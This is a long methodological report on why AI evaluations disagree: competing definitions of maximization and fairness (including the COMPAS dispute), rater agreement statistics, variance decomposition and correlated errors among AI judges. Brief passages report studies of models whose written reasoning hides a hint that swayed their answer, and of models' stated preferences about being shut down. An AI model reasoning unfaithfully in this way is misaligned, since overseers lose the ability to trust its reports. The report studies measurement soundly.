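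In this argument, Rim and colleagues assume much of what they wanted to prove. Drawing cards is a form of searching, so a questionnaire about searching ought to predict it better than one about goals. Someone can want the better deck very much and still believe that a dozen draws are enough to find it. Rim and colleagues also excluded 16 of the 140 students because they drew fewer than one card per deck. Those students may have been inattentive, but extreme satisficers would behave the same way. The experiment is good evidence that the search items track real searching, but it can't establish whether searching is what "maximization" should mean.

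Difficulty has the weakest claim to be part of maximization. Cheek and Goebel (2020), in *What does it mean to maximize?*, gave people the difficulty items from the Maximization Inventory and a separate questionnaire on indecisiveness, a trait that other psychologists already studied under that name. The two correlated at 0.85 in one sample and 0.89 in another. Random error in the answers pulls any correlation towards zero, and a standard formula estimates what it would be without the error:

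corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other),

where reliability is the share of variation in scores that is not random error. After this correction the correlations are 0.93 and 0.95, so "decision difficulty" is apparently indecisiveness under another name. That is a jangle error, and counting indecisiveness as maximization adds a jingle error. The mix-up also helps to explain the unhappy maximizers. In Cheek and Goebel's second sample, regret correlated at 0.69 with difficulty, 0.23 with searching and −0.04 with the goal of getting the best.

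Their data contain another likely jingle error. The Maximization Inventory and a short form of the Maximization Scale each have a part called "alternative search", but the two correlate at only 0.22. The short form's part has just two items, about changing radio stations and looking out for better jobs, and its reliability is only 0.34. Correcting for unreliability still raises the correlation only to about 0.39. Two evaluators could therefore agree that maximization means searching and still get quite different scores.

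### A goal, a strategy and an objection

Cheek and Schwartz propose that maximization has two necessary components, the goal of choosing the best option and the strategy of searching for and comparing alternatives. A shopper who wants the best washing machine and buys the one a consumer magazine ranks highest has the goal but not the strategy, so is not a maximizer in their sense. Difficulty and regret are possible causes or results of maximizing, and a measure that includes them can't show whether maximizing leads to them.

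They also separate wanting the best from having high standards. A satisficer may have very high standards but stops searching once an option meets them, while a maximizer may continue. Existing questionnaire items blur this distinction. Cheek and Goebel expected the seven-item version of the Maximizing Tendency Scale to correlate more with perfectionism than with "excellentism", the pursuit of very good but not perfect results. Instead, it correlated 0.50 with perfectionism and 0.59 with excellentism, so even the questionnaire that Cheek and Schwartz recommend for measuring the goal of getting the best may partly measure high standards.

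Some evidence supports treating the two components as separate. They correlate at about 0.45 in both of Cheek and Goebel's samples, which suggests that they are related but far from identical. *When Choice Is A Double-Edged Sword* (2019), which reports five studies with 1,479 participants in total, found that the goal and the strategy predict opposing experiences with choice.

The psychologist Dev Dalal and colleagues agree that maximizers want the best, but regard searching as one result of that goal. If a maximizer needs both components, they argue, the effect of wanting the best should depend on how much a person searches. Sassaman (2018), in *Who are Maximizers, Really?*, looked for this interaction in two groups of students and found none. Dowden, Dalal and Sassaman (2019), in *Understanding the Construct Maximizing*, tested 26 interactions. Five were statistically significant, but only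 two took the form that the two-component model predicts. In the rival model, people who want the best search more, and the searching then affects the outcome. That model did better, with 9 of 20 effects in the expected direction.

These results are weak evidence against the two-component model. Interactions are hard to detect, and one of Sassaman's studies had only 81 participants. Dowden and colleagues measured the goal with the nine-item Maximizing Tendency Scale, which includes items about considering every option, so it partly measured the strategy too. One could also define maximization by two components whose effects add up without interacting. The case for the rival model is also limited, because Dowden and colleagues did not test other causal orders.

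Misuraca and Fasolo called on researchers to stop producing new scales and agree on the construct, but new scales have continued to appear. *Maximizing and Satisficing in Job Search* (2026) introduces one for job seekers.

### Saving the most lives

"Maximize" has another meaning in medicine, where it usually refers to results, regardless of how long anyone searched. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) categorize saving the most lives as maximizing total benefits.

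The two meanings can recommend opposite actions. Suppose a medic has two casualties and fifteen minutes to spare. The first casualty has an 80% chance of survival at the nearest adequate hospital, and the medic could raise it to 90% by using the fifteen minutes to compare every hospital. Using them to treat the second casualty's bleeding would raise that person's chance from 30% to 70%. Comparing the hospitals gives 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 expected survivors, while treating the bleeding gives 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, so the medic maximizes expected survivors by satisficing about the hospital.

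An evaluator who scores an AI for maximization, as SoarTech did in DARPA's program, has to choose among these meanings and can easily do so by accident. If every item lists all the options and asks for one of them, the test can show whether the system picks the best option but not whether it would have searched for it. To test searching, the evaluator has to let the system ask for more options or information and count how often it does. A language model that reads a full list and picks the best entry could get top marks on the multiple-choice test and a very low score on the search test.

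### Four definitions of fairness

Fairness raises the same problem in a sharper form, because some of its definitions are mathematically incompatible. The classic examples involve a system that flags people as likely to do something, such as commit another crime or miss a loan payment. Four definitions are common:

- Equal treatment of individuals means that people who are alike in the relevant respects get the same decision, whatever their group. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, made this precise by requiring that the system treat two people no more differently than they actually differ. Someone then has to decide how to measure that difference.
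- Demographic parity means that the system flags the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates means that two rates are the same in every group. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people the system flags among those who would not reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share it misses among those who would.
- Equal predictive value means that a flag is equally reliable in every group. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who do reoffend.

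In their triage scenarios, Hu and colleagues define fairness as a version of equal treatment. The other definitions compare groups, so an evaluator can't apply them to a single decision.

To see how they conflict, write p for a group's base rate, meaning the share of its members who reoffend, and N for its size. The system correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) × N people and wrongly flags (1 − p) × FPR × N. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and solving for the false positive rate gives

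FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system produces no false positives. With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, a group with a base rate of 0.5 has an FPR of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, while a group with a base rate of 0.3 has an FPR of about 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.086.

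The table applies this to two invented systems, U and V, and two groups of 1,000 people each. In group X, 500 people would reoffend, and in group Y, 300 would. System U has equal predictive value across the groups, and system V has equal error rates.

| Measure | U: group X | U: group Y | V: group X | V: group Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 50% | 30% | 50% | 38% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 8.6% | 20% | 20% |
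| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | 80% | 63% |

An evaluator who defines fairness as equal predictive value would give U a perfect score and mark V down, while one who defines it as equal error rates would do the reverse. Demographic parity also favours V, because the gap between groups in the share flagged is 12 points for V and 20 for U. These evaluators could disagree even if they all had the same data and made no mistakes.

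The table also shows why a smaller gap is not always an improvement. System V equalizes the error rates by wrongly flagging 80 more people in group Y than system U does, and nobody in group X is better off. Readers would miss this if an evaluator published only the gap instead of each group's rates.

### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organization ProPublica, compared the tool's scores with the later records of several thousand people in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants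 and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool was fair because Black and white defendants with the same rating reoffended at about the same rate. Among those rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. ProPublica had looked for equal error rates and Northpointe for equal predictive value, and both could support their conclusions with the same records.

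The recorded base rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the formula above applies. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27%. In this sense, about 17 of the 21 points between the two false positive rates follow from the base rates alone. Northpointe therefore could not have satisfied both definitions with any tool that makes false positives, though this does not show that the gap is acceptable.

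Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had also made a data error by keeping too many reoffenders in the sample. This inflated the base rates and the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. Correcting the error changes some of the numbers but does not resolve the dispute, as one would expect if the two sides disagreed about what fairness means.

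### Replies to the impossibility result

*Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derived the conflict from this formula. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores that give a probability instead of a yes or no. Nobody disputes the mathematics, so the replies concern what it implies.

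Some philosophers argue that most of the group definitions are not requirements of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people who each hold a coin with a known bias and enter one of two rooms at random. A system predicts heads for every coin that is more likely than not to land heads. It has the best possible information and ignores which room a person is in, so it is hard to see how it could treat anyone unfairly. Yet its error rates and predictive value can differ between the rooms because the rooms contain different coins. The example rules out every criterion Hedden considers except calibration, which requires that people with the same risk score reoffend equally often in each group.

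Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends error rates as a measure of fairness. Predictive value concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness concerns how the judge should treat the defendant, and Hellman thinks the balance of errors is more relevant to treatment. Hedden's argument is probably stronger when the scores are the best possible estimates. They seldom are outside thought experiments, and when they aren't, a gap in error rates may be a sign that the system has poorer information about one group.

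In practice, near-equality may be enough. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found that many models come close to satisfying several definitions of fairness at once if evaluators tolerate small gaps. Such tolerance helps most when base rates are similar, but in the invented example they differ. To close the gap by lowering group X's false positive rate to 8.6% while keeping its predictive value at 80%, system U would have to miss 66% of the people in group X who reoffend, up from 20%.

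The base rates are also open to question, because the Broward County records show who was arrested again, not who committed another crime. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the recorded base rates will differ even if the true ones don't. The formula still holds for the recorded figures, but an evaluator who relies on them may be measuring the fairness of predicting arrests when the aim is to predict crimes.

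### Isolated bias tests and realistic use

Evaluators can't calculate error rates or predictive values for most of what a chatbot writes, because it isn't a prediction that later turns out right or wrong. They usually test instead for equal treatment, by changing a name in the prompt and comparing the answers, or for stereotyped associations. The easiest tests to run use short, isolated prompts, such as a sentence about a nurse that the model completes with "he" or "she". Developers care more about whether the model is biased when people use it.

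In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) compared gender and occupation bias in isolated prompts with the same bias in realistic use. They took three standard measures based on isolated prompts and built matching ones for bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. The standard measures had no significant correlation with the realistic ones, and they were no better than chance at identifying the model that was least biased in realistic use. Comparisons like this usually cover few models, and with ten models a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant. The study could therefore have missed a moderate relationship, though even that would be a poor basis for choosing a model.

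*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to association tests. Bai and colleagues asked eight models to pair words with social groups, then to make decisions about people, such as who should study science and who should study humanities. The associations predicted the decisions. This need not contradict Lum and colleagues, because a test may help predict which of one model's decisions will be biased and still fail to show which of two models is more biased overall. The decisions Bai and colleagues used were also artificial, and closer in form to the association test than a bedtime story is.

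Equal treatment is a contested standard for chatbots. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, point out that the correct answers to some questions depend on the group. American draft law, for example, applies only to men. A model that treats everyone alike would get this wrong, but an evaluator who counts every difference between groups as bias would approve. Wang and colleagues tested ten models on such questions and found that common methods of reducing bias can make performance worse. The same change to a model could therefore raise its score with one evaluator of fairness and lower it with another.

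Similar gaps appeared before chatbots were common. Language models represent words as lists of numbers, and early bias tests checked, for example, whether the numbers for female names were closer to those for family words than to those for career words. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2021) trained hundreds of models in English and Spanish, compared such tests with bias in practical tasks, including hate speech detection, and found no reliable correlation. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion from 19 newer models in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. They had tried to correct for noise and for mismatches between the tests, so careless comparison is a less likely explanation.

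### One attribute or several?

In conflicts like these, "maximization" or "fairness" may refer to a single attribute with several parts, of which each evaluator has measured one. Or the evaluators may be using the same word for several different attributes.

The evidence suggests that "maximization" covers more than one attribute. The goal of getting the best and the strategy of searching are correlated and fit together in Simon's account, so they are plausibly parts of one attribute. Decision difficulty is almost uncorrelated with the goal (−0.01 and −0.07 in Cheek and Goebel's samples) and nearly indistinguishable from indecisiveness, so it looks like a separate attribute. Saving the most lives is also separate, because a medic can achieve it by searching less.

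Low correlations between measures don't rule out a single attribute. Sociologists combine income and schooling into socioeconomic status, even though a person can have much of one and little of the other. Anyone who builds such an index has to defend each part and its weight, and for fairness the weights can decide which system is fairer. For example, an index could average the gaps between groups X and Y in the share flagged, the false positive rate and the predictive value. With equal weights, the average is 10.5 points for system U and 9.6 for system V, so V is slightly fairer. If predictive value counts double, the average is 7.9 for U and 11.4 for V, so U is clearly fairer.

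A defendant who will never reoffend has good reason to care about the false positive rate, and a judge who must act on a flag has good reason to care about predictive value. If the two measures are parts of one attribute, evaluators have to justify a weight for each before publishing a single fairness score. If they are separate attributes, no weight is correct, and evaluators should report each under its own name.

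## How much of the disagreement comes from the raters?

Evaluators who define fairness in the same way can still publish different scores if their raters judge responses differently. A developer trying to explain a gap between two scores should first check whether the raters applied the same rule. If they applied the same rule to the same responses, any difference comes from the raters or from ambiguities in the rule. If each evaluator has its own rule, the scores can differ even when every rater is perfectly accurate. The two cases are easy to confuse because the same statistics describe both.

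### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of responses to which two raters give the same label. It can mislead when one label is rare. In this invented example, two raters check 100 chatbot responses for unfairness:

| | Second rater: unfair | Second rater: fair |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: unfair | 2 | 4 |
| First rater: fair | 4 | 90 |

The raters agree on 92 responses. But each calls 94% of the responses fair, so two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or about 89%. Cohen's kappa gives credit only for agreement beyond this level:

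κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is low, about 0.29, because the raters agreed on only two of the ten responses that at least one of them called unfair. If they had still agreed on 92 of the 100 responses but each had called half of them unfair, kappa would have been 0.84. Kappa therefore depends on how common each label is as well as on how well the raters agree, so kappas from different tests are hard to compare.

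Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. Krippendorff's alpha does too, and it also copes with missing ratings and with scales on which a near miss should count less than a wide one. Its formula is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, gives 0.67 as the conventional minimum for alpha. The same raters can meet that minimum on one question and miss it on another. In *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), four raters coded the same works. Their alpha was 0.83 on which metric each work used but 0.54 on whether the work used it properly, which takes more interpretation to judge.

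For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the scores that comes from differences between the things rated. It has several versions. Suppose one rater gives four responses 60, 70, 80 and 90, and another scores each response 20 points lower. The version for consistency is 1 because the raters order and space the responses identically. The version for absolute agreement is only 0.45 because it counts the second rater's strictness as disagreement. The consistency version suits a developer who wants to rank systems, and the absolute agreement version suits one who has to apply a pass mark.

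### Splitting the variation by source

These coefficients put all the disagreement into one number. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits it by source. If every system answers every item and every rater scores every answer, then

score = overall mean + system + item + rater + (system × item) + (system × rater) + (item × rater) + residual.

The rater term covers a rater who is strict with everyone, and the item term covers an item that is hard for everyone. Neither changes the ranking of the systems. The system × rater term does, because it covers a rater who favours particular systems, and so does the system × item term, which covers a system that happens to do well on particular items. With V for the variance from each source, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula that, applied to AI systems, becomes

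reliability = V(system) / [V(system) + V(system × item)/I + V(system × rater)/R + V(residual)/(I × R)],

where I is the number of items and R the number of raters.

An evaluator can use this formula to decide whether to add items or raters. Suppose the four variances, in the order they appear in the formula, are 20, 40, 5 and 35. Ten items and one rater give a reliability of 0.62. Tripling the items raises it to 0.73, while tripling the raters instead raises it to 0.75. With only one rater, reliability can't exceed 20/25 = 0.80 however many items are added, because extra items don't average out that rater's leaning towards particular systems.

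In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. The benchmark accounted for 43% of the variance in scores, mostly because some benchmarks are harder than others. The model's submitter accounted for about 9%, its architecture for 4% and its type of tuning or deployment for 2%. Interactions between the benchmark and these features accounted for about another 15%, which means some kinds of model do relatively better on some benchmarks. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models by estimated general ability, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.86, but only one model from the original top 1% remained in the top 1%.

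The leaderboard analysis has no rater term, since the six benchmarks have fairly objective scoring. The rater can matter far more when someone has to judge the attribute. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, combined 11 open AI models with different prompts and scoring methods to make 880 raters, which all scored the same 189 interviews for depression. In an analysis of 330 of these raters, the choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance, while stable differences between the people interviewed explained 10.5%. Much of the effect came from differences in how strict the raters were. Two raters that were almost equally good at ranking people would have flagged 24 and 80 out of every 100. Even after the number flagged was equalized, accurate raters still made different decisions about 18% of people.

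The same method works for whole tests. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked AI models about outcomes such as being shut down, using five question formats. Only 12.4% of the variance that distinguished one model from another would have remained if the format had changed. The rest depended on the combination of model, format and outcome. Adding raters would not reduce this kind of disagreement, and Hung estimated that reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about 38 formats. The exact figures are uncertain because only five of the eight models gave enough usable answers for this analysis.

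### Correcting a correlation for noise

The formula that corrects a correlation for random error, used earlier on the maximization questionnaires, applies to AI tests too. Suppose two fairness tests correlate at 0.30 across a set of systems and have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. The corrected correlation is

0.30 / √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.46.

If the tests measured the same attribute and differed only through noise, the corrected figure would be near 1 and the observed one about 0.65. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain the gap.

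This conclusion requires a fair number of systems. With 20 systems, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.30 runs from about −0.16 to 0.66, so it just includes the 0.65 we would expect if noise were the only cause of disagreement. With 50 systems, the upper end of the interval drops to 0.53. The reliabilities must also account for every source of noise. If an evaluator calculates reliability only from agreement between raters, it leaves out the noise from the choice of test items, and the corrected correlation will be too low.

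*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) describes a real case in which correcting for noise changes almost nothing. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 news summaries, written by 16 systems, with the same instructions. For coherence, the two panels' average ratings had reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83 but correlated with each other at only 0.04. Correcting for noise raises the correlation to 0.05.

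The two panels were evidently consistent about different things. The system that wrote the summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, depending on the quality rated. For the crowdworkers, that share was about what chance would produce, while the article being summarized accounted for 11% to 16%. A developer comparing systems would learn almost nothing from the crowd's scores, however reliable they are. Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts are right, and the experts' figures may overstate how consistent they were, because they could see one another's first scores before giving their final ones.

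### Several raters, one rule

The best-known data on how people rate chatbot safety come from Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*. They had 123 Americans of varied age, gender and ethnicity each rate the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. They then removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104. Agreement within ethnic groups varied, and which group agreed most depended on the statistic. Latine raters agreed with each other most by one coefficient, while white raters did by two other measures.

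Average differences between groups tend to be small. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports how harmful people found AI-generated images. The probability that a randomly chosen woman gave a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man was 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. For Black and white raters, the figure was 0.57. When raters judged how harmful other people would find the images, the figures fell to 0.52 and 0.53. Demography explains some disagreement about safety, but a rater's group is a poor predictor of that rater's score.

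AI raters also disagree when they apply the same rules. OpenAI publishes a model specification, a document on how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three AI models the full document and asked each whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5% and o3 with 35.5%. Pairs of raters agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42.

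Zhang and colleagues read some of the disputed cases and attributed most of them to differences in interpretation. In one, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model wrote one. o3 rated the response compliant because it contained nothing false. Claude rated it non-compliant because leaving out well-established theories makes a curriculum less accurate. The specification calls for accuracy but is unclear about whether an omission can violate it. Zhang and colleagues wrote their scenarios to force a choice between two values, so agreement on everyday requests is probably higher.

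More specific rules seem to help raters agree. *VEILED-SH* (2026), a test of how AI systems respond to indirect signs of self-harm risk, gives its three AI raters a reference policy for each type of user. Across 2,001 prompts, the rates at which the raters judged a system fully aligned differed by 0.5 to 7.8 percentage points, and the raters ranked the systems in broadly the same order. The test also differs from the stress test in subject and raters, so its more detailed policies may be only part of the reason for the closer agreement.

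### Several raters, several rules

In many comparisons of automated raters, each rater applies its own definition of the attribute. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) compared seven automated safety raters that labeled about 563,000 responses as harmful or safe. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.23, and Cohen's kappa for pairs of raters ranged from 0.033 to 0.668.

The disagreement seems to come from the rules. The pair with a kappa of 0.033 consisted of StrongReject, which scores how far a response complies with a harmful request, and a general safety prompt. Both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. The pair with a kappa of 0.668 ran on models from different companies. If differences between AI models were the main cause, the pair that shared a model should have agreed more.

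Jeon and colleagues then dropped the responses on which the seven raters were divided, about 45% of the total, and kappa rose to 0.805. This was reasonable because they wanted to train a new classifier on clear cases. But no rater had become more accurate, so evaluators who report a high kappa should also report how many disputed responses they left out.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) found that the choice of automated rater can change how models rank on faithfulness, meaning whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges a hint that influenced its answer. Young used three methods to score each of 10,276 cases in which 12 models had switched to a wrong answer after a hint. A keyword search rated 74.4% of the cases faithful. Adding a panel of AI models to check the cases the search missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether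 the hint was a reason for the answer, rated 69.7% faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first when scored by the search and panel together, but seventh when scored by Claude Sonnet 4.

Raw agreement would have been misleading here too. For one type of hint, the second and third methods agreed on 82.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.35. For another type, they agreed on 80.8%, but kappa was higher, at 0.42, because "faithful" labels were less common, which lowered chance agreement.

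### Error or a difference of view

The direction of raters' disagreements can help a developer tell whether someone made a mistake. If two raters make mistakes equally often, each should be the harsher one in about half of the disputed cases. In Young's data on sycophancy hints, which appeal to someone's opinion, the second method alone classified 883 cases as faithful, and Claude alone classified two. In Aroyo and colleagues' data, the experts called a conversation unsafe when most of the crowd called it safe in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. Patterns this lopsided suggest that the raters applied different standards, though they don't show whose standard is better.

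Another check is to ask a rater the same question twice, but this catches only random slips. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) asked an automated rater from Perplexity which of two texts was funnier. When they repeated the question unchanged, its choice changed on 0.08% of pairs. They then added invented figures for how many readers had preferred each text and told the rater to judge only the texts. Swapping those figures changed its choice on 40.4% of pairs.

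A better test is to change something that should make no difference, so that any resulting change in the ratings can't be explained as a difference of view. Lin reversed the answer letters in a questionnaire, making A mean "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", and this typically changed about 20% of an AI rater's decisions.

It is harder to be sure with people. Aroyo and colleagues excluded raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. The second rule probably removes careless people, but would also remove someone who sincerely thought that none of the conversations was unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere beliefs from noise needs more work.

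The answer also depends on how the evaluator defines the attribute. In Wallach and colleagues' example, demeaning text includes comparisons of a group to animals, so a rater who overlooks such a comparison has made an error. If the definition were instead text that members of the group find demeaning, disagreement among those members would be part of what the evaluator set out to measure. A majority vote would then discard information, because a response that 45% of the group found demeaning would count the same as one that nobody did.

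### Agreement on a mistake

High agreement can't show that raters are right. Two raters who call every response fair agree completely without measuring fairness. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) makes this point with two scores for AI raters. The first is for keeping a verdict after an edit that doesn't affect the attribute being rated, and the second is for changing the verdict after a small edit that does. Seven AI raters scored 0.945 on the first and 0.319 on the second.

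Raters can also apply a bad rule faithfully. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study that measured whether AI agents working in teams asserted anything false. Under the rule, raters checked only whether a statement was incompatible with the facts, so an agent that reported a teammate's error could be marked down for repeating it. Three capable AI raters reproduced this mistake under the original scoring, and a fourth would probably have done so too.

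Even with a sound rule, raters may get the same cases wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated safety raters with human labels on 6,642 responses, most of them from deliberate attacks on AI models. For some kinds of request, the raters were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. Three of them were right on 51% to 59% of responses overall, but on only 17% to 30% of those that all the other raters got wrong. These responses were unusually hard to judge, and ordinary conversations should be easier, because the researchers selected responses that another automated rater had flagged as harmful.

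Shared errors reduce what an evaluator gains from a bigger panel. If n raters have an average correlation of r between their errors, they carry about as much independent information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

raters. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten AI raters built from five open models, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4. Some of these shared errors could be mistakes in the answer key, which would make accurate raters look wrong together.

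It is less clear that related models share more errors than unrelated ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Hossain and colleagues found hardly any difference among leading models, with 0.40 between models from one company and 0.42 between models from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine raters from seven families were worth about two. Mixing families may help, but it doesn't come close to making raters independent. (If two evaluators use the same AI rater, its errors can also make their tests look more alike than they are.)

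An AI rater can agree closely with human labels and still lead an evaluator to a wrong conclusion. Suppose two systems each give fair answers 80% of the time, and an AI rater labels 1,000 answers from each. It calls 50 of the first system's unfair answers fair and makes no other mistakes. The rater then agrees with the human labels on 97.5% of answers, with a kappa of about 0.92, but it reports 85% for the first system and 80% for the second. That difference would be statistically significant on a standard test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations in which false findings of this kind remained common at an agreement of 0.90 and fell to the normal rate only above 0.99.

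## How can a shared value be told apart from a shared method?

Two fairness tests can agree because they share a question format or an AI rater. Systems that are better at multiple choice, for example, will tend to do well on any multiple-choice test, whatever its subject. Psychologists call this a method effect. A method here is any part of the procedure that an evaluator could also use to test a different attribute, such as the question format or the way raters score answers.

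In 1920 Edward Thorndike suspected a method effect when ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated at 0.63. The two qualities seemed unlikely to be so closely related, so the raters had probably let a general impression of each teacher affect both ratings. But clever teachers might really have better voices, and a single set of ratings can't rule this out. Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that clearly demonstrating a method effect requires measuring several attributes by several methods.

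### Crossing attributes with methods

Every test combines an attribute with a method, and scores can vary because of either. Campbell and Fiske therefore cross the two. A researcher picks at least two attributes and at least two methods, tests every attribute by every method, and correlates each set of scores with every other set. The resulting table is the multitrait-multimethod matrix ("trait" is the psychologists' word for what this report calls an attribute). It has four kinds of cell:

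| What the two scores share | Campbell and Fiske's term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| attribute and method | monotrait-monomethod (reliability) | fairness by multiple choice, tested twice |
| attribute only | monotrait-heteromethod (validity) | fairness by multiple choice and fairness in dialogues |
| method only | heterotrait-monomethod | fairness and maximization, both by multiple choice |
| neither | heterotrait-heteromethod | fairness by multiple choice and maximization in dialogues |

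Campbell and Fiske give one criterion for convergence and three for discrimination:

- Tests of the same attribute by different methods should correlate clearly above zero. If they don't, there is no evidence that they measure anything in common.
- They should correlate more strongly than tests that share neither attribute nor method. Otherwise the agreement may come from something that affects every score, such as how capable a system is in general.
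- They should also correlate more strongly than tests of different attributes that share a method. Otherwise the choice of method affects the scores more than the attribute does.
- The attributes should be related in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses. If fairness is closer to honesty than to maximization in multiple choice, it should also be closer in dialogues. A pattern that appears with only one method probably comes from that method.

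Tests of the same attribute should correlate more strongly with each other than with tests that differ in both attribute and method. Published tests often failed this check, though Campbell and Fiske admit it seems almost too obvious to mention. One test, meant to measure social intelligence through memory for faces, sense of humour and recognition of other people's mental states, apparently measured nothing that an ordinary mental ability test didn't. In data from 1936, its three parts correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with parts of the ordinary test that used a different kind of task.

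The methods also need to be as different as possible. Campbell and Fiske treat reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with many degrees in between. Two multiple-choice fairness tests that correlate at 0.8 are therefore closer to a repeat of one measurement than to independent confirmation. Two clearly distinct methods are enough to show convergence, but discrimination is never complete, because an evaluator can show that a fairness score differs from a maximization score and an honesty score, but not from everything else it might be confused with.

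### An invented matrix

Suppose a developer tests 200 systems for fairness (F) and maximization (M), using multiple-choice questions (1) and dialogues that a rater judges (2). All the numbers are invented, and reliabilities are in brackets.

| | F1 | M1 | F2 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: fairness, multiple choice | (0.85) | | | |
| M1: maximization, multiple choice | 0.60 | (0.85) | | |
| F2: fairness, dialogues | 0.30 | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
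| M2: maximization, dialogues | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 | (0.80) |

The two methods partly agree on each attribute. The fairness tests correlate at 0.30 and the maximization tests at 0.45, and with 200 systems neither correlation is likely to be due to chance. Both are well above the correlations of 0.10 and 0.15 between tests that share neither attribute nor method. So the scores contain some information about fairness and about maximization that doesn't depend on the method.

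But the shared method matters more than the shared attribute. Fairness and maximization correlate at 0.60 in multiple choice and at 0.55 in dialogues, which is higher than either attribute's correlation with itself across methods. On average, tests that share nothing correlate at 0.125, tests that share an attribute at 0.375 and tests that share a method at 0.575. Sharing an attribute adds 0.25 to the correlation, and sharing a method adds 0.45. Noise in the scores doesn't explain this, since correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between the fairness tests only to 0.36. (With just two attributes there is no pattern of relations to compare, so the last of Campbell and Fiske's criteria doesn't apply.)

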